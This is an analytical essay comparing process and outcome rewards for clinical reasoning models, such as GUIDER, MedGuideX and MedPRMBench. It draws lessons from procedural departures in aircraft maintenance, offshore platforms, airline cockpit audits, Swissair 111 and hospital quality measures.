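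The pathway credit can still have a strong effect because comparing attempts within a group, here of four, rescales the differences between their rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1.08, 1.04, 1.04 and 0. The three right attempts get signals of +0.64, +0.55 and +0.55, and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the quality of the pathway hardly matters. If the fourth attempt is also right and earns 1.04, the best pathway gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The model therefore mostly learns to answer correctly until it can do so reliably, then learns to write better pathways. When all four attempts are wrong, it learns nothing from this reward, whereas FaithMed can still learn from the steps.

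Bhatt and Zitnik did not test GUIDER without the rule that wrong answers earn nothing, so the rule's contribution is unknown. They varied the number of proposals. With one proposal, accuracy was 77.1, lower than the 80.1 from training on answers alone. Accuracy rose to 80.3 with two proposals and 82.5 with four, then levelled off.

They take this as evidence that a model should get credit for several valid pathways. But the formula scores every proposal against the same annotated pathway. If that pathway is the British one and a proposal follows a Brazilian one that shares no steps with it, the proposal has zero coverage and contributes nothing. The extra proposals probably help mostly by supplying different wordings and partial versions of one pathway. They also make the reward less dependent on any one poor proposal.

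Measuring overlap by shared words can also fail to match steps that mean the same thing but use different words, as Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge. It can treat different steps as identical too, because the program ignores common words and any word of one or two characters. "Stage II" and "stage IV" both become "stage", and "no metastases" becomes "metastases". The rule about wrong answers probably limits the harm, since a model that gets the stage wrong will often choose the wrong treatment.

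GUIDER's advantage was less clear on questions from other sources. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) uses records of real patients, though a language model generated most of its guideline trees and clinical experts did not independently verify them. GUIDER averaged 2.4 out of 5 on this benchmark, compared with 1.75 for training on answers alone. A score of 2 means that a recommendation is only weakly related to the reference, and a 3 means that it is partly supported. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bhatt and Zitnik had not trained for the task, scored 2.6.

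Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, did almost the reverse of GUIDER when they trained models to answer questions about medical images. When the answer is wrong, their method penalises invalid steps, with heavier penalties for earlier ones, so an invalid first step is penalised about 2.7 times as much as an invalid last step. When the answer is right, it does not single out any step. A step counts as valid if it agrees with the reference reasoning or helps to reach the right answer, so an unfamiliar line of reasoning can still earn credit. Across four models, average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

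### Why the results differ

FaithMed's criteria don't require a particular reasoning path, so having several valid paths to an answer causes little trouble. For example, any sensible way of answering a question about a child will include the child's age in the search. Imitating one annotated path per case, by contrast, teaches the model that path even when others are valid.

FaithMed's models can also look up facts, so rewarding better searches brings them new information, such as the formula for a medical calculation. Bhatt and Zitnik's models had to recall the guideline from the patient description alone, and writing a neater pathway adds no facts. The training also differed in strength, because FaithMed added a small step score to its reward while the pathway model learned by copying whole pathways. Finally, FaithMed started with much smaller models, which may have had more to gain.

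No experiment has tested these explanations separately, but Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B with FaithMed's method on their own task. It scored 77.8 for accuracy and 66.9 for adherence, compared with 80.1 and 54.5 when trained on answers alone. FaithMed's reward therefore also seems to have increased adherence but reduced accuracy on these questions, which suggests that the task matters as well as the type of reward. The comparison may have been unfair to FaithMed, though, because most of its criteria concern searching and using retrieved evidence, and would have had little to score if the model could not search.

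*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the pattern harder to explain. Shen and colleagues converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 small computer programs and ran them on invented patients. A language model turned each run into a written explanation, and a 9-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these explanations. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on the final recommendations alone. Its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.9%.

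When they also rewarded reasoning that another model judged consistent with the guideline, average accuracy was only 56.2%, and accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks. For MedGuideX, then, imitating pathways came with a gain in accuracy, and rewarding them reduced it. In Bhatt and Zitnik's comparison, the harm came from imitation. The two projects used different written explanations, training questions and tests, and any of these could explain the different results.

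Shen and colleagues also trained the model on how changing one fact about a patient affects the recommendation. They then tested it on 100 pairs of cases from guidelines it had not trained on. The cases in each pair differed by one fact that should change the recommendation. The model got both cases right in 51 pairs, compared with 35 before training. This test is more demanding than asking for one recommendation, because a model that has memorised a typical pathway will tend to miss such changes.

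In the same test, the trained model gave the right recommendation in 68% of cases, but its written reasoning properly supported a right recommendation in only about 60%. Roughly one right recommendation in eight lacked adequate written support. The model gave more right recommendations after training than before, but the proportion lacking adequate support was about the same.

### Other ways to score clinical steps

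Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, scored reasoning against a graph of linked facts instead of a guideline. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro explain difficult cases, used other models to turn each explanation into a graph, and then pruned the graph to the links needed to reach the conclusion. The process reward depends on how many of the graph's facts the model being trained mentions, how many of the links it states, and how many of those links form one unbroken chain. If a graph has four links in a row and the model states the first, second and fourth, it scores 3/4 for links and 2/4 for the chain.

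When Mu and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the unpruned graph, its performance collapsed. They suggest the extra detail left the model too little room to explore. Even the pruned graph records how one language model explained the case, so a doctor's valid reasoning could score badly against it.

The MedCEG paper's comparison with AlphaMed, a model trained on answers alone, shows that models with the same accuracy can differ widely in the quality of their written reasoning. Both models scored 75.4% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. When other language models rated the reasoning behind correct answers, MedCEG averaged 8.64 across five qualities, while AlphaMed scored as low as 0.98 for logical coherence.

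A reward can also check facts without dictating how the model reasons from them. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a liver cancer model whose process reward checks nine items, such as the size of the tumour and whether the cancer has spread. All sound reasoning about treatment needs correct facts, so this part of the reward does not penalise unfamiliar reasoning.

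All of these methods need a reliable scorer. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench* to test how well models detect bad clinical steps. They inserted 14 types of error into reasoning about 6,500 questions and had 86 physicians review the material. In one example, the altered reasoning relies on an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis.

The best general model Zheng and colleagues tried, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards both finding errors and accepting correct steps. A process reward model trained on similar material scored 86.6. It caught 97.5% of steps with wrong numbers, but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. It was weakest at noticing omissions. Surgeons describing operations omitted decisions more often than anything else, so such a scorer might miss the same gaps in a model's reasoning.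 Zheng and colleagues created the errors deliberately, and scorers may do better or worse on mistakes that models make on their own.

Step scores helped little in choosing between finished answers. Zheng and colleagues used them to weight votes among 64 attempts, which raised accuracy by only 0.24 to 1.10 points over a simple vote. Choosing the single attempt with the best step scores did worse than the simple vote in five of six comparisons. Lightman's team had gained much more in mathematics, with a far larger scorer.

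### Where the right answers come from

In most of these tests, the right answer comes from an examination or a guideline. If a guideline recommends a drug and a model advises against it because the patient is frail, the benchmark marks the model wrong even if the patient would have been better off without the drug. The benchmark also gives full marks to a model that follows an outdated recommendation. *MedGUIDE* acknowledges that its decision trees give broad strategies for managing a disease rather than recommendations for particular patients.

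A guideline-based benchmark counts every departure from the textbook as an error, so a higher score cannot show whether following the textbook is better than what experienced clinicians do.

Using doctors' decisions as the standard does not solve the problem. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* tests models on three benchmarks, but only one, a set of 1,000 lung cancer cases called LungCURE, uses a clinician's own decision as the reference. A high score on LungCURE shows that a model agrees with clinicians, including when they follow a bad habit.

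To find out whether rewarding these steps helps patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes such as survival, side effects and quality of life with and without the trained model. The 72-year-old woman with lung cancer is invented, so the benchmark can record that the model chose the option that allows for more chemotherapy, but not whether more chemotherapy would have helped her.

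## Aircraft hangars and an oil platform: skilled departures from written procedure

Guideline-based benchmarks treat departures from the guideline as errors, but researchers in resilience engineering think safety depends partly on workers who adjust written procedures. These researchers study how people keep risky systems working as conditions vary, and they expect the procedures to fit badly some of the time.

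Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, took this approach at a petrochemical plant in the southern United States. They filmed 14 operators moving chemicals between storage tanks and rail cars or trucks. Of 1,422 steps, 32.9% differed from the written procedure, yet the operators completed every task. Some differences were extra precautions. In a later interview, one operator described inspecting the bottom of a rail car before loading it, because a broken hatch there could let dirt into the product.

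But workers can complete a task and still leave a hazard behind. In aircraft maintenance, a fault may not show up until long after the mechanic has gone home.

### What a mechanic's signature means

For *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) surveyed technicians at four companies working under European regulations. They approached technicians who had just finished a job and were walking back from a departing aircraft or returning a task card to its rack. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask whether the technicians had consulted the official procedure in the maintenance manual, whether they had followed it and, if not, why not.

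Of the 286 technicians who answered, 34% said they had not followed the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%). Not all of these departures reflected skill. Technicians who had consulted the manual but not followed it were more likely than others to say that the task card was unclear or that they had used guesswork or trial and error.

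The technicians gave these answers while the job was fresh in their minds, but the answers are still self-reports. A technician who missed a step without noticing would have said they followed the manual, and one who feared punishment might have said the same.

The rate ranged from 30% at one company to 47% at another, but the differences were not statistically significant. The companies clearly differed in how they managed safety, so McDonald and colleagues concluded that technicians share a professional culture largely independent of their employer. However, the survey was small and could have missed real differences.

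Some technicians said that their signature on a job certified that the aircraft was airworthy, not that they had followed the prescribed steps. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) writes that supervisors take the same signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedure. Mechanics may lack the right tool or part, or have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults. They improvise, teach one another what works and keep unofficial notes. The signed form and the safely flying aircraft look the same to the supervisor whichever method the mechanic used.

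Audits often fail to correct this impression. At two of the four companies, auditors checked documents and facilities but did not watch anyone work. Managers were partly aware of the gap, since they often admitted that following procedures to the letter would hugely delay production. A process reward model that receives only a written chain of thought is in much the same position as a supervisor who has only a signed form.

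In *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked workers and administrators at a large chemical company how often workers departed from procedures. The 26 workers' estimates averaged 30.8% of the time, and the 13 administrators' estimates averaged 19.8%. The three administrators who relied on internal error reports guessed about 5%, probably because a departure that causes no trouble rarely leads to a report. Individual estimates ranged from 0% to 90%, and the workers came from one site while the administrators came from several, so the averages are only a rough guide.

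### Whether departures cause accidents

*Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes the case for compliance. In the investigations it covers, failure to follow procedures contributed to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events. Many of these failures were slips or lapses of memory, but deliberate violations contributed to between 15.5% and 47% of accidents and incidents.

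A helicopter crashed near Las Vegas in 2011, killing all five people aboard. Maintenance staff had not followed the guidance on reusing a self-locking nut, and had either left out a safety pin or installed it badly. Investigators also blamed fatigue, work schedules and insufficiently detailed instructions, so this was not clearly an expert choosing a better method.

Dekker objects that figures from accidents alone cannot show that departures are dangerous, because departures may be just as common before safe flights. The comparison needs both rates:

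relative risk = (share of events with a departure ÷ share without) ÷ (share of ordinary tasks with a departure ÷ share without)

Mechanics told McDonald and colleagues that they departed from the manual in 34% of ordinary tasks. Assuming that rate is accurate, a task with a departure is about 1.7 times as risky as one without if deliberate departures feature in 47% of events, and about 0.4 times as risky if they feature in 15.5%. The published figures are therefore compatible with departures being either harmful or protective.

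Even this comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and periods, and investigators count only the departures they think contributed to an event. In a better test, observers would record both departures and errors during ordinary work, as they have done on airline flight decks.

### Flushing a column on a simulated oil platform

Some departures from procedure matter more than others, but an overall rate doesn't show this. In *Performance Analysis Technique*, Ashraf, Jei and colleagues examined one short task in enough detail to judge each departure. They used video from hard-hat cameras in a high-fidelity training simulator of an offshore oil platform.

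The platform has a vessel that separates the fluid from a well into oil, water and gas. A column attached to the vessel shows the liquid level inside, and workers regularly flush the column to keep the reading accurate. The written procedure has 16 steps, which amount to the following:

1. Ask the control room to switch the level controller to manual.
2. Close the two valves that connect the column to the vessel.
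3. Drain the column into a bucket.
4. Slowly open a vent at the top to release the gas.
5. Close the vent and drain, reopen the two valves and check that the column refills.
6. Empty the bucket into the tank for wet oil, which is oil that still contains water.

Four researchers independently compared the video with the procedure and then settled their disagreements. For each step, they asked whether the worker had skipped it, done it out of order or done it in the wrong manner. They found one departure of each kind:

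| What the worker did | Kind of departure | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the two connecting valves in the opposite order | Order | Acceptable |
| Opened the vent quickly instead of slowly | Manner | Unacceptable |
| Did not empty the bucket on camera | Skipped step | None given |

Ashraf and colleagues reached these judgements by linking each step to higher-level goals. Closing the two valves isolates the column so that the worker can flush it. Flushing keeps the level reading accurate, which helps the whole system run safely. The column is isolated once both valves are shut, so changing the order in which the worker closed them did not affect the higher goals.

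Opening the vent quickly also seemed to achieve its immediate purpose, since the gas came out and the worker finished flushing the column. But the gas is under pressure, and releasing it suddenly could injure the worker or damage the relief valve. The departure therefore conflicts with the top-level goal of safe operation for people and equipment.

The method depends on someone listing the right goals. The goals in this study do not mention disposing of the drained fluid, so they give little help in judging what happens if a worker leaves a bucket of oil standing on the platform. (The worker may have emptied it off camera.)

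Nothing went wrong, so the outcome did not distinguish the harmless departure from the dangerous one. The paper reports that the worker completed the task without incident "in all three instances", which could mean three runs or the three departures. Even three runs would prove very little, because if opening the vent quickly caused an accident half the time, there would be a one in eight chance of three uneventful runs. By the usual 95% standard, three runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 63%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at the same standard would take about 3,000 uneventful runs.

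The simulator's column also may not have contained gas at working pressure. If it did not, opening the vent quickly could not have hurt anyone, no matter how often the workers did it.

An outcome-supervised model would get full marks for this performance. A scorer that compared each step with the manual would mark down all three departures, including the harmless one. A scorer that judged steps by their goals could accept the change of order and penalise the fast vent, but only if its designers knew the reason for the word "slowly" in the manual. A procedure that includes the reason for each step would therefore be a better basis for a rubric than one that lists only the steps.

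### Dekker's two models and the double bind

Dekker describes two ways of thinking about procedures:

| | Procedures as rules | Procedures as resources |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The safest way to do the job | Guidance that cannot cover every situation |
| What using it requires | Matching the situation to the rule | Judging whether and how the rule fits |
| What makes work safe | Following procedures | Skill in deciding when and how to adapt them |
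| How to improve safety | Teach procedures and enforce them | Find out why practice differs, and train people to adapt |

He favours the second. One of his examples is the checklist airline pilots complete before landing. Most items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and a computer could do them. But when he was writing, no airliner had fully automated the list, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, and pilots have to fit the items around their other tasks.

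Dekker describes a double bind for people who meet a surprise. They can fail by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits, and be blamed for being inflexible, or by adapting it without knowing enough, and be blamed for breaking the rules. He does not conclude that people should adapt whenever they see fit.

Stricter enforcement makes one kind of failure rarer and the other more common. Suppose a crew meets 100 surprises, and the procedure is the wrong response to 20 of them:

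| | Followed the procedure when it was wrong | Departed from it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The crew at first | 8 of 20 | 12 of 80 |
| With stricter enforcement | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| With better judgement | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Enforcement reduces the total number of mistakes from 20 to 18, but it nearly doubles the number of times the crew follows a procedure that doesn't fit. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistakes do more damage. Better judgement reduces both kinds. Giving a model extra reward for following a document works like enforcement, because the model then departs from the document only on stronger evidence.

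Dekker acknowledges that it is unclear how to teach this judgement. Goteman proposes training pilots in which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded.

### Swissair Flight 111

Dekker illustrates the double bind with Swissair Flight 111, which crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in September 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. In his account, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and start dumping fuel soon to reach a safe landing weight. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. Dekker describes this as "rote rule following" that became increasingly irrelevant as the fire spread.

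He took this account from a *Wall Street Journal* article published in January 1999. The official investigators did not publish their final report until March 2003, after he had finished his paper. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* gives this timeline:

| Time since the first unusual smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 min 37 s | The pilots report smoke and ask to divert |
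| 4 min 58 s | They choose Halifax |
| 10 min 16 s | They decide to dump fuel |
| 13 min 31 s | The autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14 min 4 s | They declare an emergency |
| 20 min 40 s | The aircraft hits the water |

The pilots of Swissair 111 thought the smoke came from the air conditioning. The fire was spreading above the ceiling, where regulations did not require detectors, and the smoke probably stopped entering the cockpit for a while. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, the pilots' preparations, including the decision to dump fuel, were consistent with not knowing that the aircraft was on fire.

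The investigators calculated that the pilots could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had begun descending when they first reported smoke. According to an extract posted online as *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, the earliest they could have reached the runway was more than two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and systems would have been failing throughout the approach.

Dekker's reading was more plausible before the final report. The newspaper article *SWISSAIR* (Koring, 2000) described simulations in which the pilots might have been able to land if they had understood the danger and descended immediately.

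The accident is therefore a poor example of people who died because they failed to adapt. The investigators also found that the written procedures were inadequate. The crew had no procedure or training for aggressively searching for the source of smoke while quickly preparing for a possible emergency landing.

One detail does support Dekker's second model. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that Swissair had separate checklists for smoke from the air conditioning and smoke of unknown origin. Pilots were supposed to use the first only if they were certain of the source. Using the second checklist cut power to several systems and made the aircraft harder to fly. The pilots therefore had to diagnose the smoke themselves before they could choose a checklist.

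### How departures become normal

The main objection to a favourable view of departures is that workers may gradually lose sight of the risk. Scott Snook called the slow movement of practice away from written rules "practical drift" in his 2000 book about how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept departures as ordinary. She developed the idea in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after lift-off.

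Dekker, who draws on both, explains how this can happen without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Designers often write rules for the worst case, so on most days the rules seem excessive. Managers can easily measure punctuality and output, but not how much safety workers have given up to achieve them. When a small departure causes no harm, it becomes the new standard, and the next departure is small by comparison.

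Experience may not correct the mistake. Suppose opening the vent quickly injures someone once in 2,000 times, and a worker does it 50 times a year. After ten years, the worker has about a 78% chance of having seen no injury. Most experienced workers would sincerely report that the quick method is safe, and newcomers would learn it from them. Doctors face a similar problem when patients would recover under any treatment.

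Ashraf and colleagues worry about both departures they judged. Time pressure could make the fast vent common practice, and changing the valve order could become a habit that workers carry into situations where the order matters. McDonald and colleagues accept that the technicians' professional culture provides useful flexibility. But they warn that once the unofficial method becomes routine, it is "impervious to scrutiny", and nobody has an objective standard of safety to compare it with.

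Snook and Vaughan both studied drift by working backwards from disasters, so their studies cannot show how often practice drifts without causing one, or how often it drifts towards something better. The surveys and videos of ordinary work covered periods too short to show whether practice was changing.

Key and colleagues recommend that managers correct departures even when operations are running smoothly, and also check that the procedures are accurate and usable. Dekker warns against just telling people to comply, because managers then learn nothing about why the gap exists. The column-flushing study suggests treating the two departures differently. The company could rewrite the procedure to allow either order for the connecting valves, if that is safe in other situations too. For the vent, it could explain the danger more clearly, train workers to open the vent slowly, or fit a device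 that keeps it from being opened fast.

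## Airline cockpits: when departing from procedure goes with more errors

Since the 1990s, airlines have used the line operations safety audit to count departures from procedure on ordinary flights. A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat and records what the crew does. By 2013, the audits had produced more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines. Crews who deliberately broke a procedure also made more mistakes of other kinds.

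### How the audit works

The method began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines asked researchers at the University of Texas to check whether pilots used the lessons of a new teamwork course on ordinary flights. Pilots may behave differently when they think someone is examining them, so Klinect, Murray and colleagues, in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, insist that crews can refuse an observer and that observers write down no names, dates or flight numbers. Management and the pilots' association must also sign an agreement that nobody will use the results to discipline a pilot. Klinect and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using the results that way in over 2,200 flights.

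Most observers are pilots from the same airline. Continental Airlines also used some non-pilots, but only once they could land the aircraft in a simulator, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). Observers code three kinds of event:

- threats, which arise outside the crew's control and make the flight more complicated, such as a storm or a late change of runway
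- errors, in which the crew departs from what it or the airline intended
- undesired aircraft states, such as a wrong altitude, which reduce the margin of safety

The observers also record how the crew handled each error. An error counts as mismanaged if it leads to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. Afterwards, a panel of airline staff checks the records against the company's procedures. If an observer logged a missed callout that no written procedure requires, the panel corrects the entry. The audit therefore treats the written procedure as the standard, even if that procedure is bad.

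*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) defines intentional noncompliance, one type of error, as a conscious violation of regulations or the airline's procedures. Common examples are running a checklist from memory, skipping altitude callouts and doing taxi duties while the aircraft is still on the runway.

Observers have to infer whether an error was intentional. Some crews openly discuss breaking a rule in front of them. Otherwise, the main clue is repetition. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records one intentional error.

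### How strong the link is

Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports a talk by James Klinect, who runs the company that keeps the audit archive. Observers had recorded at least one deliberate departure on 49% of flights, and those flights had more unintentional errors too:

| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
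| Two or more | 7.5 |

Klinect reported that crews who deliberately depart from procedure are two to three times more likely to make other errors or mismanage threats. The averages in the table are 1.9 and 3.6 times the figure for flights with no such departures.

Military crews also depart from procedure often. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell analysed 700 observations from 2019 to 2023 at Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport and refuelling arm. Crews deliberately deviated from procedure at least once on 40% of flights, usually in how they used a checklist or divided work between the two pilots. They mismanaged a deviation on only 10% of flights, and this rarely led to an undesired aircraft state. Cord and Powell treat the deviations as a sign of flawed processes, and the command has since simplified checklists and changed procedures.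 They don't count other errors on the same flights, so their analysis does not test Klinect's correlation.

### What could explain it

Errors caused directly by a deliberate departure, such as a wrong setting that a skipped checklist would have caught, seem to explain only a small part of the difference. Klinect said that crews mismanaged about 20% of deliberate departures. If each of those led to one more error, a flight with one departure would have about 0.2 extra errors, but the actual difference was 1.8. Observers probably missed some of the consequences, but they would have had to miss most of them for direct causation to be the main explanation.

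Deliberate departures also don't seem especially likely to go wrong. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that errors of all kinds went wrong about 25% of the time, based on an earlier set of 4,500 flights.

Carelessness could account for much of the rest. A crew that carelessly skips the checklist may also be careless about checking instruments, so making it read the checklist would fix only part of the problem. The way observers infer intention exaggerates this pattern, because when a crew repeatedly forgets the same callout, they record the omission as deliberate.

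Bad rules could have the same effect, because long, fussy checklists give pilots more steps to skip on purpose or get wrong by accident. Merritt and Klinect describe many deliberate departures as "proven shortcuts" and say that a high rate can often mean an airline has too many procedures. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that complacency and poor procedures usually occur together.

They also found large differences within a single airline, where deliberate departures made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another. Pooling groups this different can create a correlation by itself. Suppose two airlines each fly 100 flights. At the first, 80 flights have a deliberate departure and every flight has five other errors. At the second, 20 flights have a departure and every flight has two other errors. Departures make no difference to the number of other errors at either airline, but when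 the flights are pooled, those with a departure average 4.4 other errors and those without one average 2.6. Klinect's published averages pool the whole archive, so some of the gap may arise this way.

Hard flights are a less likely explanation, because crews faced about the same number of threats on average whether or not they broke a procedure. But the count gives a violent thunderstorm and a minor delay equal weight, so the flights could still have differed somewhat in difficulty.

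Researchers could narrow this down by comparing flights within the same fleet, but an experiment would be better. An airline could simplify a checklist for a randomly chosen half of its crews. If those crews followed it more closely and also made fewer other errors, the old checklist was probably part of the problem. If they followed it more closely but made as many other errors as before, carelessness would be a more likely explanation.

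The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2011), has a rule of thumb for maintenance audits, which is that auditors should suspect the technicians if 5% of them skip a step and the procedure if 50% do. This rule works better for a single procedure than for Klinect's archive, where the 49% of flights with at least one departure includes departures from any rule on the flight. A crew that had 50 chances to break a rule and did so only 1.3% of the time would still have a 49% chance of at least one departure. Nearly every crew ignores one particular procedure, and the rule of thumb is better suited to that case.

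### The rule that crews rarely follow

An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing. Airlines typically require this by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable below that height, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away to try again.

Blajev and Curtis (2017) reported in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land from 95% to 97% of these. Klinect's observers recorded a similar share in their audits. Of the unstable approaches they saw, 87% ended in an uneventful landing, 10% in a landing that was long, short or well off the centreline, and 3% in a go-around.

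These sources overlap, because Blajev and Curtis drew on Klinect's work. But their project also examined recordings from almost 500,000 flights and found go-arounds, for any reason, on 0.29% of approaches. If 4% of approaches were unstable, at most about 7% of the unstable ones (0.29 ÷ 4) could have ended in a go-around. So the claim that crews nearly always land from unstable approaches holds for the industry as a whole, though a couple of airlines privately told the project team that their compliance was close to 100%.

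The report's claim that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents is weaker. It multiplies 83%, the share of runway excursions (accidents in which the aircraft leaves the runway) that a go-around could have prevented, by 65%, the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing. But excursions make up only about 33% of accidents, and using that share instead of 65% gives 27%. Elsewhere, the report applies a figure of over 80% to all approach and landing accidents, which would support the higher estimate. Just over half of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so always following the unstable-approach rule would not have prevented those.

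Unstable approaches still seem much riskier than stable ones. According to *Examining Unstable Approaches*, a report by the airlines' trade association, IATA, they contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If they made up 4% of approaches, they were about eight times as likely as stable ones to end in an accident, or (26 ÷ 74) ÷ (4 ÷ 96). This figure is rough because the data come from different years and bad weather can cause both the instability and the accident.

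### Why pilots thought the criteria unrealistic

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots, who disagreed with the rule mainly about height. They thought the aircraft should be on the right path by roughly 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet, or lower in some conditions.

Blajev and Curtis also criticised the rule. It applies the same limits to a long, dry runway as to a short, slippery one. The Foundation's own guidance let pilots who were circling to land finish lining up as late as 300 feet, which makes it hard to believe that being slightly off course at 900 feet is dangerous. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flagged an approach only when it exceeded more than one limit, although the rule usually required a go-around for exceeding any one of them.

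Dislike of the rule does not explain who broke it, however. The researchers took pilots who had experienced both outcomes and randomly asked them to recall either a go-around or a landing from an unstable approach. These are average answers on a scale from 1 to 6:

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
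| Thought afterwards that they should have decided differently | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Pilots who landed agreed with the policy about as much as those who didn't. Those who landed had seen less risk at the time, and many later regretted landing. This counts somewhat against the view that the rule is simply wrong and experienced pilots know better. However, the evidence comes from the pilots' own accounts, and they may have remembered the danger in a way that justified what they did.

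Managers often did not know how large the gap was. Of the 128 managers in a separate survey, 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, averaging 20%.

### Changing the rule and changing the pilots

Going around has its own risks. Short-haul pilots do it only once or twice a year, long-haul pilots even less, and one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore wanted crews to go around only when continuing was the greater danger. They proposed replacing the single cut-off with three checks:

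| Height above the ground | What the crew should have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Landing gear and flaps set for landing |
| 500 feet | Fully stable approach |
| 300 feet | Fully stable approach; if not, go around without hesitation |

A crew that misses either of the higher targets may continue if it can still meet the next one. Curtis told the magazine Premium on Safety (2020) that pilots slightly outside the limits needed a "reasonable expectation of being on at the next gate".

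The 300-foot limit comes from a bad case in which the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. US rules allow the engines eight seconds to deliver enough power to climb. In that time the aircraft would fall 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8, or 200 feet, leaving 100 feet to spare.

To improve compliance, the report recommended that airlines set targets, install automatic warnings and follow up, without punishing the crew, on every landing from an unstable approach. It also recommended that the pilot who is not flying call out the aircraft's state at each check, and keep calling if something is wrong. The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new criteria, so the 2017 report contains no evidence that they work.

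Suppose 400 of 10,000 approaches are unstable under the old rule, and 100 of those are still unstable at 300 feet. Crews go around on 12 approaches, all of them among those 100.

| | Go-arounds required | Go-arounds flown | Landings that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, pilots fly as before | 400 | 12 | 388 |
| New rule, pilots fly as before | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| Old rule, half of crews comply | 400 | 200 | 200 |
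| New rule, half of crews comply | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Changing only the rule raises compliance from 3% to 12% without changing any flights. Changing only the pilots' behavior adds 188 go-arounds. About 19 of them might be hazardous, and many would replace landings that carried little risk. Changing both adds 38 go-arounds, all from the approaches that stayed unstable longest. A language model's guideline adherence can likewise rise because developers retrained the model or because someone corrected the guideline, so the score should be checked against results.

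Airlines can also reduce the number of unstable approaches. Continental's 1996 audit showed that the airline had no clear guidance on when to abandon an approach. Continental made changes across the company and trained every pilot in managing errors, and by 2000 approaches that failed its criteria had fallen by 70%. It changed too much at once for anyone to credit the drop to the guidance or the training alone.

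Klinect found that airlines with unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights typically set an earlier target, 1,500 feet, and talked to pilots who had missed it. An earlier target gives crews more time to correct their speed, but it can lead them to depart from a different procedure. On one audited flight, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots. The captain ordered the co-pilot to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and never told the controller.

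## Hospitals: what happened when clinicians were rewarded for process

American hospitals have to publish the results of their safety audits, whereas airlines keep theirs away from anyone who might punish a pilot. Since the early 2000s, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has tied payments and public scores to particular steps of care. This is probably the closest thing to a large test of process supervision on people, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

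### Measuring steps or results

The physician Avedis Donabedian divided the quality of care into structure, process and outcome in a 1966 article, which *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* revisits fifty years later. Structure is the setting, such as the staff and equipment. Process is what people do for the patient, such as giving a woman with pneumonia an antibiotic within four hours. Outcome is the effect on the patient's health, such as whether she survives.

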